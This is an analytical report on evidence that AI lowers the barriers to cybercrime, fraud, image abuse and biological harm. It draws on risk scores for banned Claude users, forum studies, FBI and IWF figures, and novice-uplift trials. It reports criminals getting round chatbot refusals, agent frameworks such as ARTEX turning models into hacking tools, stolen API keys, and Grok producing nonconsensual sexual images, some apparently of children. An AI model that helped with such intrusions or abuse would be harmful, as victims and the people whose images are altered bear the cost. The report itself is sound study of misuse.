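The threat part covers the user's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection. The vulnerability part measures how much the model could contribute to the harm, not flaws in a victim's software. Products that can automate actions, such as Claude Code, get more points. The impact part covers actual and potential consequences.

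Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the risk zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack missing any of the three fails. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which users deserved attention, even when some facts about them were unknown. Multiplication would give a zero to one of their examples, someone who has clearly set out to write malicious software and succeeded but has no known victim yet. Another example is an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a dangerous program, with no harmful intent.

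Adding the scores, though, can rank a user who has harmed nobody above one who has. A user who scores 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact gets 60, while one who scores 10, 15 and 30 gets 55. The total is therefore a poor measure of damage, although an investigator might well want to look at the first user before the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

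### From 33% to 56%

The share of the accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that more people are using AI for cyber operations and that their activities carry more risk.

Nearly all of the change was from low to medium risk. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) reports that Verizon analysed 793 of the accounts, covering the first 11 months, and rated fewer than 1%, or at most seven, as high or critical risk. If Anthropic used the same scale throughout, at most 46 of the 832 accounts were high or critical risk, even if all 39 added in the final month were.

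A modest rise in scores can also push many accounts over a threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, raising the average by about 6 points would increase the share of accounts over the threshold from 33.5% to 56.1%.

The share could have risen even if the number of dangerous users had not. Suppose a sample contains 100 low-risk accounts and 50 medium-risk ones in the first half of a year, then 40 and 50 in the second. The medium-risk share rises from 33% to 56% only because there are fewer low-risk accounts. This could happen if Anthropic got better at banning clumsy users before they left enough detail to be included in the sample. A sample chosen for its detail therefore can't show that the number of offenders is growing.

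Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. For example, investigators might have seen more of what each user did and so found more concerning activity. But the median user employed AI for 16 techniques in both halves, which suggests that investigators were not simply recording more activity per account.

Improvements in the models could also raise the scores, because the vulnerability part of the score depends on what the model can do. Someone who made the same requests in early 2026 as in early 2025 might have scored higher because a newer model could answer them better. That person would be more dangerous without being more skilled. A move towards agents seems a less likely explanation, because people who used only Claude Code had similar scores to people who used only the chat interface, even though Claude Code earns more points.

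Guru and colleagues also point out that the growth was concentrated in the activities their scoring weights most heavily, including lateral movement. Users who did this averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole sample. If the score gives extra weight to these activities by design, the shift towards them and the rise in scores are largely the same finding.

The study is reasonable evidence that the Claude users Anthropic caught were getting help with more dangerous work. It is much weaker evidence about offenders in general, because it leaves out those who used other companies' models and those Anthropic didn't catch.

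### Skill and risk among the banned users

The study claims that a user's technical skill is a poor predictor of how dangerous their use of AI is. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the total score, so that it wouldn't be correlated with itself, and compared it with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives about 0.08, so differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Anthropic adds that the least-skilled users applied AI to about 16 techniques on average and the most-skilled to about 20.

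Some of that weakness may come from the way the study measured skill. Claude graded it from the user's prompts and use of tools. A short instruction to an agent might come from an expert who knows that nothing more is needed or from a beginner who has nothing more to say, and the commands that follow show the agent's ability as much as the user's. Random errors in the grades would make the correlation look weaker than it is. If half of the variation in the grades were error and the rest of the score were accurate, the true correlation would be

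0.28 / √0.5 ≈ 0.40.

Even that correlation between skill and risk is weak, but this does not show that AI weakened it. Criminals with little skill were buying or copying tools long before AI, so skill may never have predicted risk very well. Testing whether AI made a difference would require similar scores for attackers who did not use it.

A high score also doesn't mean the person succeeded. A beginner who asks for help inside a hospital's network but achieves nothing may still look alarming to an investigator.

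Most of the help that users asked for was available elsewhere. According to Munera, the median technique in Verizon's analysis already appeared in 55 known malicious programs, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. AI's advice may add little risk when someone can already find and run those programs. An agent that runs them for someone adds more risk, particularly if that person could not have run them alone.

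### What criminals say to each other

The best-known sceptical evidence comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a paper by researchers at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. They selected 97,895 AI-related discussions, started between November 2022 and December 2025, from a database of more than 100 million posts on criminal forums and chat channels. They closely analysed about 3,200 of these discussions, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others.

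They found plenty of interest in AI but little sign that it had helped beginners commit technical crimes. People with some programming ability used chatbots to save time on ordinary coding, often for legitimate jobs or hobbies. Beginners gained little because they could not tell which part of the code was wrong or ask for the right correction. They were usually better off with the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums. When someone posted an attempt to build a criminal tool with AI, more experienced members often mocked it.

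Products sold as chatbots for criminals attracted many requests for free access but few accounts of success. The apparent developers of one product eventually admitted it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get similar results elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues found no credible reports of members using AI to discover new flaws, and almost no discussion of using agents to run a criminal business.

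Forum members also complained that mainstream models' refusals had become increasingly hard to get round from late 2024. Methods that worked usually stopped working within days or a week. Many members turned to open-weight models on their own computers, which were slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards help even when people can defeat them, because the repeated effort makes crime harder to scale up. The complaints support this conclusion for people who post on forums, but they are weaker evidence about well-funded groups that can assign someone to deal with refusals. Anthropic's 832 accounts also show that many people made some progress before the company stopped them.

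Another forum study found that criminals rarely mention AI. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examined about 373,000 posts and comments, up to January 2026, from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark web forum. Only 0.30% mentioned AI, and 62% of those mentions were in the hacking community. The bank fraud community had three mentions and the money laundering community had five. Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities where members share knowledge, but even in the hacking community it appeared in only 1.04% of the content. Mentions became about 20 times more frequent after ChatGPT's release. The study relied on a keyword search, though, and someone who uses AI every day may see no reason to mention it.

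### What the forums may miss

Open forums don't show everything criminals do. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (2026), which classified nearly 122,000 opening posts, notes that some offenders keep quiet about their crimes. Hughes and colleagues could not see invitation-only groups, and some communities may have moved to services such as Telegram.

They argue that success would leave traces anyway, because if AI were transforming technical crime, somebody should be selling tools and guides for it, as criminals have done with earlier innovations. This is a good argument for anything people can profit from selling, but it is weaker for a method that loses value when others copy it. A thief whose agents can break into online shops has little reason to sell the method to rivals who would target the same shops. Criminals also don't need a market for a framework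 that its developer gives away on a public website, as happened with Cairn and ARTEX.

*Cybercriminals gave AI a go and came away disappointed, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reported the research in May, but the data ended in December 2025. Hughes and colleagues later added discussions up to 10 July 2026. They found that forum members had widely adopted Claude for coding since January, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Members also talked more about agents, mostly for dull administrative work and running bots.

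Even the longer forum sample ends before August, when investigators recorded attacks with the free frameworks ARTEX and Cairn. The forum evidence therefore predates the spread of these frameworks, although some free AI hacking tools already existed. Anthropic's sample ends earlier, in March.

An attack framework can greatly change what a person gets from the same model. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models on a hacking test, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13 points, 67 behind the leader. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the model rivalled the leader once the firm connected it to an attack framework. Forum members who failed with a chatbot in 2025 might do much better with a framework now. Researchers could check this by repeating the forum study with posts from August onwards.

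### How most offenders can gain little while attacks multiply

Suppose 1,000 offenders each carry out two attacks a year. AI then becomes available, and 950 of them get nothing from it. The other 50 learn to run agents well and carry out 100 attacks each. The yearly total rises from 2,000 to 6,900, with those 50 people responsible for 72% of it, although the typical offender still carries out two attacks.

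A researcher who interviewed 20 of these offenders, chosen at random, would have a 36% chance of meeting none of the 50. Most offenders outside the 50 would truthfully say that AI had disappointed them. A security company investigating a random selection of attacks would find that the 50 were responsible for nearly three-quarters of them. Forum studies mostly cover typical offenders, while incident reports cover those who attack most, so both can be accurate.

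This would also explain how beginners on the forums could be disappointed while the campaign tried to attack more than 1,200 online shops. But neither the forum studies nor Anthropic's study measured how much harm each offender caused, so the claim that a few people cause most of it is plausible but unproven. The closest figures are for how much people write. On Dread, 8.8% of accounts were active in at least three of the six areas of fraud that Sundriyal and colleagues distinguished, and these accounts wrote 48.4% of all the content, almost ten times as much per account as the rest. Crime may be just as concentrated, but how much someone writes doesn't necessarily show how much they steal.

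The sources seem to disagree about who benefits. Hughes and colleagues found that AI mostly helped people who already had skills, whereas Guru and colleagues found that skill hardly mattered. This is partly because the forum researchers looked for useful results, while Anthropic scored how worrying a person's activity was. The tools also differed, as about 80% of the banned users had used Claude Code, while many of the forum discussions concerned chatbots.

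The relevant skill may also have changed. Guru and colleagues think the most dangerous users stand out for the software they build around a model to link the stages of an attack. The espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. Someone can be good at building such software without being an expert at breaking into computers. That ability will also matter less as free frameworks improve.

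### New offenders or busier ones?

If attacks increase by half, the number of offenders may have grown by half, or the same offenders may each be attacking more often. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* and the model by Murray and colleagues both separate these possibilities. The difference affects what governments should do, because arresting 50 prolific criminals would help a great deal if they caused most of the harm, but much less if thousands of beginners were each attacking once or twice.

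Most of the documented cases are consistent with existing offenders doing more. The espionage group that took up ARTEX in October, for example, had already been active for years. The security company ReliaQuest found that AI let a range of established groups "achieve more, faster, with less effort" without changing their basic methods (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*). Investigators have not shown that a beginner was responsible for any of the campaigns described earlier. But they rarely know who the attacker was, and established groups are easier to recognise because companies already have records of them.

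Investigators have to tell offenders apart before they can count them. That is harder when many offenders use the same framework, because different people leave similar traces. One person with ten control panels can also look like ten people. Cryptocurrency payments, rented servers and the operators' instructions may be better clues to who is responsible than the attack itself.

With reliable identities, researchers could estimate the number of offenders nobody has caught by using a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose one security company identifies 60 operators, another identifies 50, and 10 appear on both lists. The second company has then found one-sixth of the first company's operators. If it finds the same share of all operators, the total is about

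60 × 50 / 10 = 300.

If attacks triple the next year but the lists have the same lengths and overlap, the estimate is still about 300 operators, which would mean each is attacking more on average. If the overlap drops to four, the estimate rises to 750, which would point to many new offenders. The method assumes that operators on one list are no more likely to be on the second list than operators missing from the first. In practice, careless operators are more likely to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low. Comparing years would still be useful if that bias stayed about the same.

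Even if the number of offenders grew, researchers would need to know what the newcomers could do before they had AI to prove that the skill barrier had dropped. Court records, interviews with people under arrest and the early history of their accounts could help. An AI company could follow users from their first suspicious request and see whether those who began with little knowledge later completed work that similar people without agents could not.

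Some newcomers may already be skilled. Hughes and colleagues found forum users increasingly worried about AI taking programming jobs, and some complained that freelance work was becoming scarce. They warn that layoffs could push legitimate developers into crime. AI would then create new offenders by taking away their income, even if it taught them nothing about hacking.

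## Does AI lower the barrier equally for fraud, image abuse and biology?

In crimes other than hacking, the amount of work left for the offender after a model produces its output can vary widely. A fraudster with a convincing email still has to get somebody to pay. A man who makes a fake sexual image of a colleague has done much of the harm as soon as the image exists. Someone with correct laboratory instructions still has to carry them out by hand.

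Engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much the remaining work matters. If AI can do a share *d* of a job, and does that share *k* times faster than a person, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *d*) + *d*/*k*).

Suppose AI does its share of a job 100 times faster than a person would. If it can do the whole job, the job takes a hundredth of the time. If it can do 90%, the job is only about nine times faster, and if it can do 20%, about 1.25 times, so a year-long project still takes more than nine months. This calculation is about time, but skill works in a similar way, because a beginner gains little if AI can't do the parts that the beginner can't do.

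### Better messages or more of them?

AI can make each fraudulent message more convincing or let fraudsters produce more messages for the same effort. Phishing experiments mostly measure how convincing the messages are.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the best-known experiment, from 2024, in which Heiding and colleagues used software to research targets online and write to them automatically. About 54% of recipients clicked, roughly as many as when human experts wrote the messages, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. Effective automated phishing is older than chatbots. In an experiment Seymour and Tully published in 2018, a tool that drew on people's social media posts got between 30% and 66% to click.

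In phishing, AI lowers the skill barrier for beginners and extends experts' reach. A beginner who could previously manage only traditional phishing would get 4.5 times as many clicks per message with the 2024 system. An expert would get no more clicks per message but could leave the research and writing to the software. An expert who wrote 20 messages a day would get about 11 clicks, while software that sent 2,000 equally good messages would get about 1,080.

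Newer studies suggest there is less to gain from making AI-written messages still more convincing. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written phishing messages with four levels of personalisation. Participants chose to open the link in 36.9% of cases. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the most personalised messages 7.6 points more convincing than the least personalised. Each extra level raised the odds of opening the link by about 28%. If 30% of people would open the least personalised message, about 47% would open the most personalised one. That gain is useful to a fraudster, but sending twice as many of the least personalised messages would bring in more clicks.

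Participants in this study chose what they would do with a message, so the 36.9% isn't comparable with the 54% who clicked in 2024. The ratings also can't show whether a person would have written better messages, because AI wrote all of them.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written emails that drew on public social media data with phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. A different group of people judged each set, and the two groups had about the same knowledge of phishing. The AI-written emails had a somewhat higher average rating for realism, 4.17 against 3.77. Among the 35 AI-written emails, the more personalised ones tended to arouse less suspicion.

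None of these experiments followed the fraud beyond the first response, and most of the money is lost later. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 191,561 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center about phishing and related impersonation, with average losses of about $1,100. It also lists 72,984 complaints about investment fraud, with average losses of about $118,500. Investment fraud often takes weeks of conversation, and an experiment that ends with a click provides little evidence of how well AI can keep that up.

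### What the FBI counted

The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to count complaints involving AI. They made up 22,364 of about a million complaints (2.2%) and $893 million of the $20.9 billion in losses (4.3%).

The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions artificial intelligence. The label would therefore apply to a complaint from someone who lost money to a fake company boasting of its AI trading software, even if the criminals had used no AI, but not to one from a victim who never suspected that a chatbot had written the emails. The FBI believes that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved.

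The breakdown by type of crime suggests the same. Only 0.4% of phishing complaints mention AI, although writing a short, plausible message is one of the easiest things a fraudster can ask a chatbot to do. The share is 6% for investment fraud, which often uses fake videos of celebrities or executives. Victims may later recognise these videos as AI, whereas a well-written email gives them much less to notice.

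AI-related complaints had an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of that difference arises because investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 when the complaint mentioned AI and $118,500 overall. Even this smaller gap may not be due to AI, since people who lose more may write more detailed complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

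The figures also can't show growth, because the FBI did not use the label in earlier years. According to CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*, Jason Bilnoski of the bureau's cyber division pointed to the new section as evidence that AI-enabled attacks were already having a measurable impact. The section shows that people report large losses in cases where they mention AI, but to show an impact, the FBI would need to know how much the same criminals would have stolen without AI. Bengio and colleagues say the use of AI for scams and intimate images is well documented, but systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited.

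### What a fraudster still has to do

The largest investment scams use cryptocurrency and cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. A scammer befriends the victim online, introduces a fake trading platform and shows them false profits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammer demands taxes and fees, then disappears.

Nearly all of this is conversation, which a model can produce. The FBI writes that AI lets scammers quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. But the organised groups in Southeast Asia that run most of these scams already have very cheap labour, because they force trafficked people to do the work. AI therefore adds less for them than for a lone fraudster, who could previously talk to only a few victims at a time.

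The criminals then have to collect the money. Cryptocurrency was involved in 74% of AI-related losses, compared with 54% of all losses, and a victim who pays this way may not need a bank to approve the final transfer. When the money goes through a bank, a delay or a phone call can stop the fraud even after the victim has been deceived. In email fraud against businesses, for example, an employee usually has to make a payment that a colleague could question. Businesses reported losing $30 million to email fraud involving AI, about 1% of their reported losses to email fraud, though as with phishing, the true share is probably higher.

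Reported losses from voice cloning are small so far, despite the attention it has received. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Cloning lets fraudsters convincingly imitate a particular person's voice, which most could not do before, however skilled they were. The caller still has to know whom to imitate and whom to call, and to collect the money before the victim reaches the real relative.

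### When the output is the harm

A fake sexual image of a real person can humiliate them even if the colleagues passing it round all know that software made it. A phishing email fails if the recipient realises it is fake, so fraud needs higher-quality output than image abuse does. Once the image is made, the offender doesn't need to do any further work, find a buyer or get the victim to cooperate.

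The chatbot Grok showed how much convenience matters. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photos that others had posted. They needed only a short request in ordinary language, and Grok posted the result publicly under the original photo. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate covers all sexualised images, so it doesn't measure how many people had their photos altered without their consent.

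Apps that make clothed people look naked had existed for years, so Grok gave its users little that a determined offender could not already get. But an offender no longer had to find an app, install it and perhaps pay for it. Millions of people already had Grok, the photos and an audience in front of them, and many would probably never have looked for a specialised tool. An analyst who assessed marginal risk only by what each user could do might have overlooked this and judged the new feature fairly harmless.

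The same concentration made the problem easier to reduce. In January, X first limited the feature to paying users and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. A company can change a product for all its users in a day, which it can't do with a model that people already run on their own computers.

### Counting abusive images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, has the most detailed figures on illegal images of children. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that IWF analysts identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40% in the headline compares six months with twelve, so if the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 2.8 times that of 2025.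 Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

Those figures exclude videos, which increased even faster in 2025. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reports that the IWF found 3,440 AI videos that year, up 26,362% from about 13 in 2024. The absolute number is more informative than the percentage because the 2024 count was so small. Many of the videos showed recognisable real children.

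AI material is still a small part of what the IWF deals with. IWF's *Annual Report 2025* records 311,610 confirmed reports of child sexual abuse material of all kinds in 2025. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) records 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated material that year, up from 193 in 2024. That is about one for every 635 confirmed reports. The share of images could be quite different, because one report can contain a single picture or thousands. Analysts may also mistake some AI images for photographs, which would make the AI count too low.

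The IWF finds images after somebody has shared them, and its totals depend partly on where its analysts look. Reports from victims provide a separate check. Under-18s in the UK can use a service called Report Remove to have sexual images of themselves blocked online. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed the image was fake or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be roughly double the 2025 total. The figures include ordinary photo editing as well as AI, and some of the rise may come from more children knowing about the service. Still, the IWF totals and the victim reports both show a steep increase, despite having different weaknesses.

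Fake images can also make sextortion easier. In this crime, a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. The criminal usually has to win the victim's trust and persuade them to send a picture, but can skip both steps by making a fake from an ordinary photo. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025. It labelled only 1,764 extortion complaints of any kind as AI-related, so the older method is probably still more common. However, victims won't always know or say how a picture was made.

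### The legal response

AI-generated child sexual abuse material is already illegal in Britain. The government has also made it an offence to adapt a model to create such material or to distribute such a model. According to Pandey, developing one carries a sentence of up to five years. These offences let the police act before anyone has made an image, which matters because a single model can produce any number of them.

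In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Removal limits how far an image spreads, but an image can circulate through a school or an office in less than 48 hours, and the victim first has to find out that it exists.

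Neither approach directly requires the maker of a general-purpose chatbot to prevent the images. The IWF wants binding rules that would make companies build safer models, and IWF (2026) used its latest figures to urge the European Union to act. Unlike a removal rule, which applies to each image after it is posted, such rules would have applied to Grok before its users posted millions of images.

### Written tasks in biology

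A beginner's success could do the most damage in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This cautious standard leaves open how much help the models give. Two studies published in February 2026 tried to measure that help, one with written and coding tasks and the other in a laboratory.

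In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Some worked with leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and others had only the internet. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9).

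The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions for which expert scores existed. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could search the internet but not use AI. The result might have been less striking if they had also had hours to work, or AI. Still, it is remarkable that a novice with a model can answer written questions better than a hurried specialist without one.

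The study was only partly randomised. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written tasks, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47, who could program, did the coding tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to work either with or without AI. Some participants had previously worked on testing language models, so they may have been better at using them than most beginners. The effect is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

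In many cases the models did better alone than the novices did with their help. The novices asked the wrong questions or failed to use good answers. On a written task, an offender could avoid this problem by leaving the whole job to the model.

### Novices in a laboratory

The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, took place in a real laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete a series of tasks that together resembled a complex procedure with both legitimate and harmful uses.

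Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions for the tasks, so they had to work out the methods and choose the right materials themselves. The comparison group could read websites and watch videos, but the researchers blocked AI services on that group's devices and network. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The models had no classifiers to block dangerous requests.

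Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core of the procedure. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). With so few completions, the trial could have failed to detect even a doubling of the rate.

The results for parts of the procedure were more favourable to AI. In the most promising task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But excluding people who dropped out can make the groups less comparable, and the researchers tested four tasks separately, which raised the odds that at least one would show a significant difference by chance.

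The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This resembles the "onboarding" uplift in RAND's intrusion trial, where AI helped novices most at the start.

The researchers also combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helped at all at 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. Still, the upper end of the range suggests that the AI models did not multiply novices' success by three or four.

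### Why the two results differ

Novices with AI did about four times as well as novices without it at answering questions on a computer, and perhaps 1.4 times as well at a physical task in the laboratory. The ranges for these estimates narrowly avoid overlapping, with the laboratory range ending at 2.62 and the computer range beginning at 2.63. The two studies measured different things, so the exact gap means little. But both used leading models from around mid-2025, so better models in one study are unlikely to explain the difference.

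Practical skill is a more likely explanation. People learn to handle equipment by using it, and a written explanation can't fully replace that. Participants with AI asked about 23 questions a day, and 60% of these participants uploaded pictures for the models to analyse. Yet both groups named YouTube, where videos show what to do by hand, as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without AI became more convinced that the models would have helped.

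Mistakes are also a bigger setback in a laboratory. An agent that fails to break into a website can try something else seconds later, at almost no cost. Someone whose experiment fails may lose days of work, use up materials and still not know what went wrong. A model can suggest ten possible causes, but the person has to test them one at a time.

The trial also removed some obstacles that a real offender would face. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, whereas an offender would have to obtain them, and suppliers may screen orders. But the participants were mostly students with eight weeks and no strong reason to persist. A determined person could take longer and look for help from someone with experience. These differences affect how often novices succeed, with or without AI, and it is hard to say whether they would make AI's contribution larger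 or smaller.

### What could change the pattern?

The hard challenges in RAND's intrusion trial stopped being an obstacle once agents could do the work themselves, because every step took place on a computer. An agent can't do the hands-on part of a biology experiment, so a better model removes less of the novice's difficulty.

AI has lowered the barrier most where the work is entirely digital. Making sexual images is the clearest case. Fraud comes close, but the fraudster still has to persuade a victim and move the money. Intrusion is digital until the attacker tries to turn access into money, a step that spies can skip. Much of the work in biology is still physical.

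Laboratory automation could weaken this pattern. If a novice could send instructions to a machine, or pay a company to do the experiment, they would no longer have to do the physical work themselves. The safety of such services would then depend on whether the people running them noticed what the customer was trying to make. Models that watch through a camera and correct mistakes as they happen could also teach practical skills better than the chatbots of 2025 did. A trial could test this by giving one group such help and the other only videos.

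For digital harms, the barrier can also rise again. Grok became less useful for abuse when X changed it, and banks can make fraud harder to complete even if they can't make the messages less convincing. Such measures work best at points most offenders have to pass through, and someone who makes images on their own computer and shares them privately passes through very few.

A small uplift in biology may still matter more than a large one in fraud, because the possible harm is much greater. Suppose 1,000 people a year each attempt a $1,000 fraud, and AI raises their success rate from 10% to 40%. The added loss is $300,000 a year. If ten people a year each attempt a biological attack that would cost $100 billion, and AI raises their chance of success from one in a million to 1.4 in a million, the expected added loss is $400,000 a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real chances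 well enough to do this calculation properly. The laboratory trial could not have detected a change that small, however many students had taken part.

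## How do capable models reach people who would misuse them?

An agent can supply much of the skill for an intrusion, but an attacker still needs access to a capable model. Few attackers train their own. Instead, an attacker can open an account with the company that runs a model, use somebody else's account, or download an open-weight model. Attackers can also download a framework, which usually contains no model but supplies the expertise to turn one into a hacking tool. These routes are easy to combine. The operator who attacked 1,200 online shops used the free framework Cairn with both DeepSeek's models and Claude Code, according to Forlini.

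### Ordinary accounts

The simplest route is to sign up and pay. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an attacker who used Claude Code, a product anyone can subscribe to, together with OpenClaw, a free agent framework. The tools helped the attacker run an operation that scanned millions of targets and exploited more than 900 of them. Its success rate was well below one in a thousand, compared with about one in twelve for the online shops. The operation was closer to what Herley calls a scalable attack.

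A provider can refuse requests from an ordinary account, monitor it for misuse and ban its user, so attackers have a reason to use an intermediary. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that pass customers' requests on to American models. This gets customers round geographic restrictions and makes them harder to trace. The advisory is about companies that copy models, but such resellers could also hide attackers. If the provider bans a reseller's account, the attacker can move to another reseller.

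### Stolen accounts

Software usually gets access to a paid model with a key, a string of characters that works like a password. Whoever has the key can use the model, and the key's owner gets the bill.

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a test with decoy servers that held fake cloud credentials. Over six days, an operator took 53 of them and, within ten seconds of each theft, tried them on Amazon's service for running AI models. The owner of real credentials could not have cancelled them by hand in that time. The operator asked for the cheapest model, probably to check whether the credentials worked.

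According to Greig, several groups with links to China used ARTEX for the larger operation that Amazon described on 13 November 2026, which used stolen keys to run AI agents that searched for more keys. The French journalist Baba Aissa (2026) covers the same finding in *Pirater pour survivre* ("hacking to survive"). The agents looked for AI applications that were open to the internet, because these hold keys to the models they use. But Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out that Amazon's evidence came from decoy servers, not victims. It is good evidence of what the agents were trying to do, but it doesn't show how many real keys they got.

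If an attempt costs $4 and one in fifty succeeds, such an operation pays for itself only when the average stolen key provides more than $200 of model use before its owner notices. An average that high is possible, since some users lost as much as $1,700 in the attack on the coding platform OpenCode, according to Forlini. That would pay for about 400 attempts at the cost of the September campaign. If every key had a $50 spending limit, however, the thieves would lose money on average, even if they stole just as many keys.

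A stolen account lets thieves work under a name that the provider has no reason to suspect. If the provider checked the owner's identity, the thieves benefit from that check too. Saving money may not be their main motive, since attempts cost so little.

### ARTEX after its removal

The developer of ARTEX removed its code on 8 October 2026, the day after CrowdStrike reported the attacks on South Korean banks, but this did little to limit access to the framework. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists modified versions, translations, archived copies and a commercial edition that attackers could still get.

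The largest published count of ARTEX copies in use comes from the security company Intezer, which looked for control consoles in internet scans that another company, Validin, made between 1 June and 24 November. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), Intezer found 8,427 consoles, 7,596 of which (90%) first appeared after the original was taken down. An English translation came out the day the original disappeared. By late November, nearly 18,500 people had bookmarked the translation on a code-sharing site, roughly ten times the FBI's estimate for the original in its first ten weeks.

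Use of ARTEX was already growing fast before the developer removed the code. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August. If June and July were no busier, at least 700 or so of the 831 consoles found before the removal must have appeared in September and early October, or about 130 a week. After the removal, the rate was between 900 and 1,300 a week. The Hacker News writes that the removal was supposed to slow ARTEX down and that "the opposite happened", but the figures don't show that the removal made things worse, because the earlier growth might have continued anyway and the reports of bank thefts gave ARTEX a lot of publicity just as the code came down. Nobody knows what the rate would have been if the developer had left the code up, but the removal clearly came too late to contain ARTEX.

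The number of people using ARTEX is also much lower than 8,427 suggests. Intezer counted internet addresses, so it counted a console again each time the console moved to another server. The median console stayed at one address for eight days. An operator who moved a console every eight days from the day of the removal until 24 November would appear in the count about six times. Many of the consoles also belonged to researchers and to professional testers with permission to attack the systems they test.

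Other companies counted the consoles online at about the same time. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reports that Censys found 1,465 machines with exposed consoles in early November. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) gives 1,608 live consoles and 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX at some point. Intezer found about 4,200 online during the last week of its data, but a weekly total isn't comparable with a count at one moment. If every console stayed up for eight days, the weekly total would be almost twice the number online at once, so 4,200 would mean about 2,200 at once. That would still be an increase of more than a third in under three weeks.

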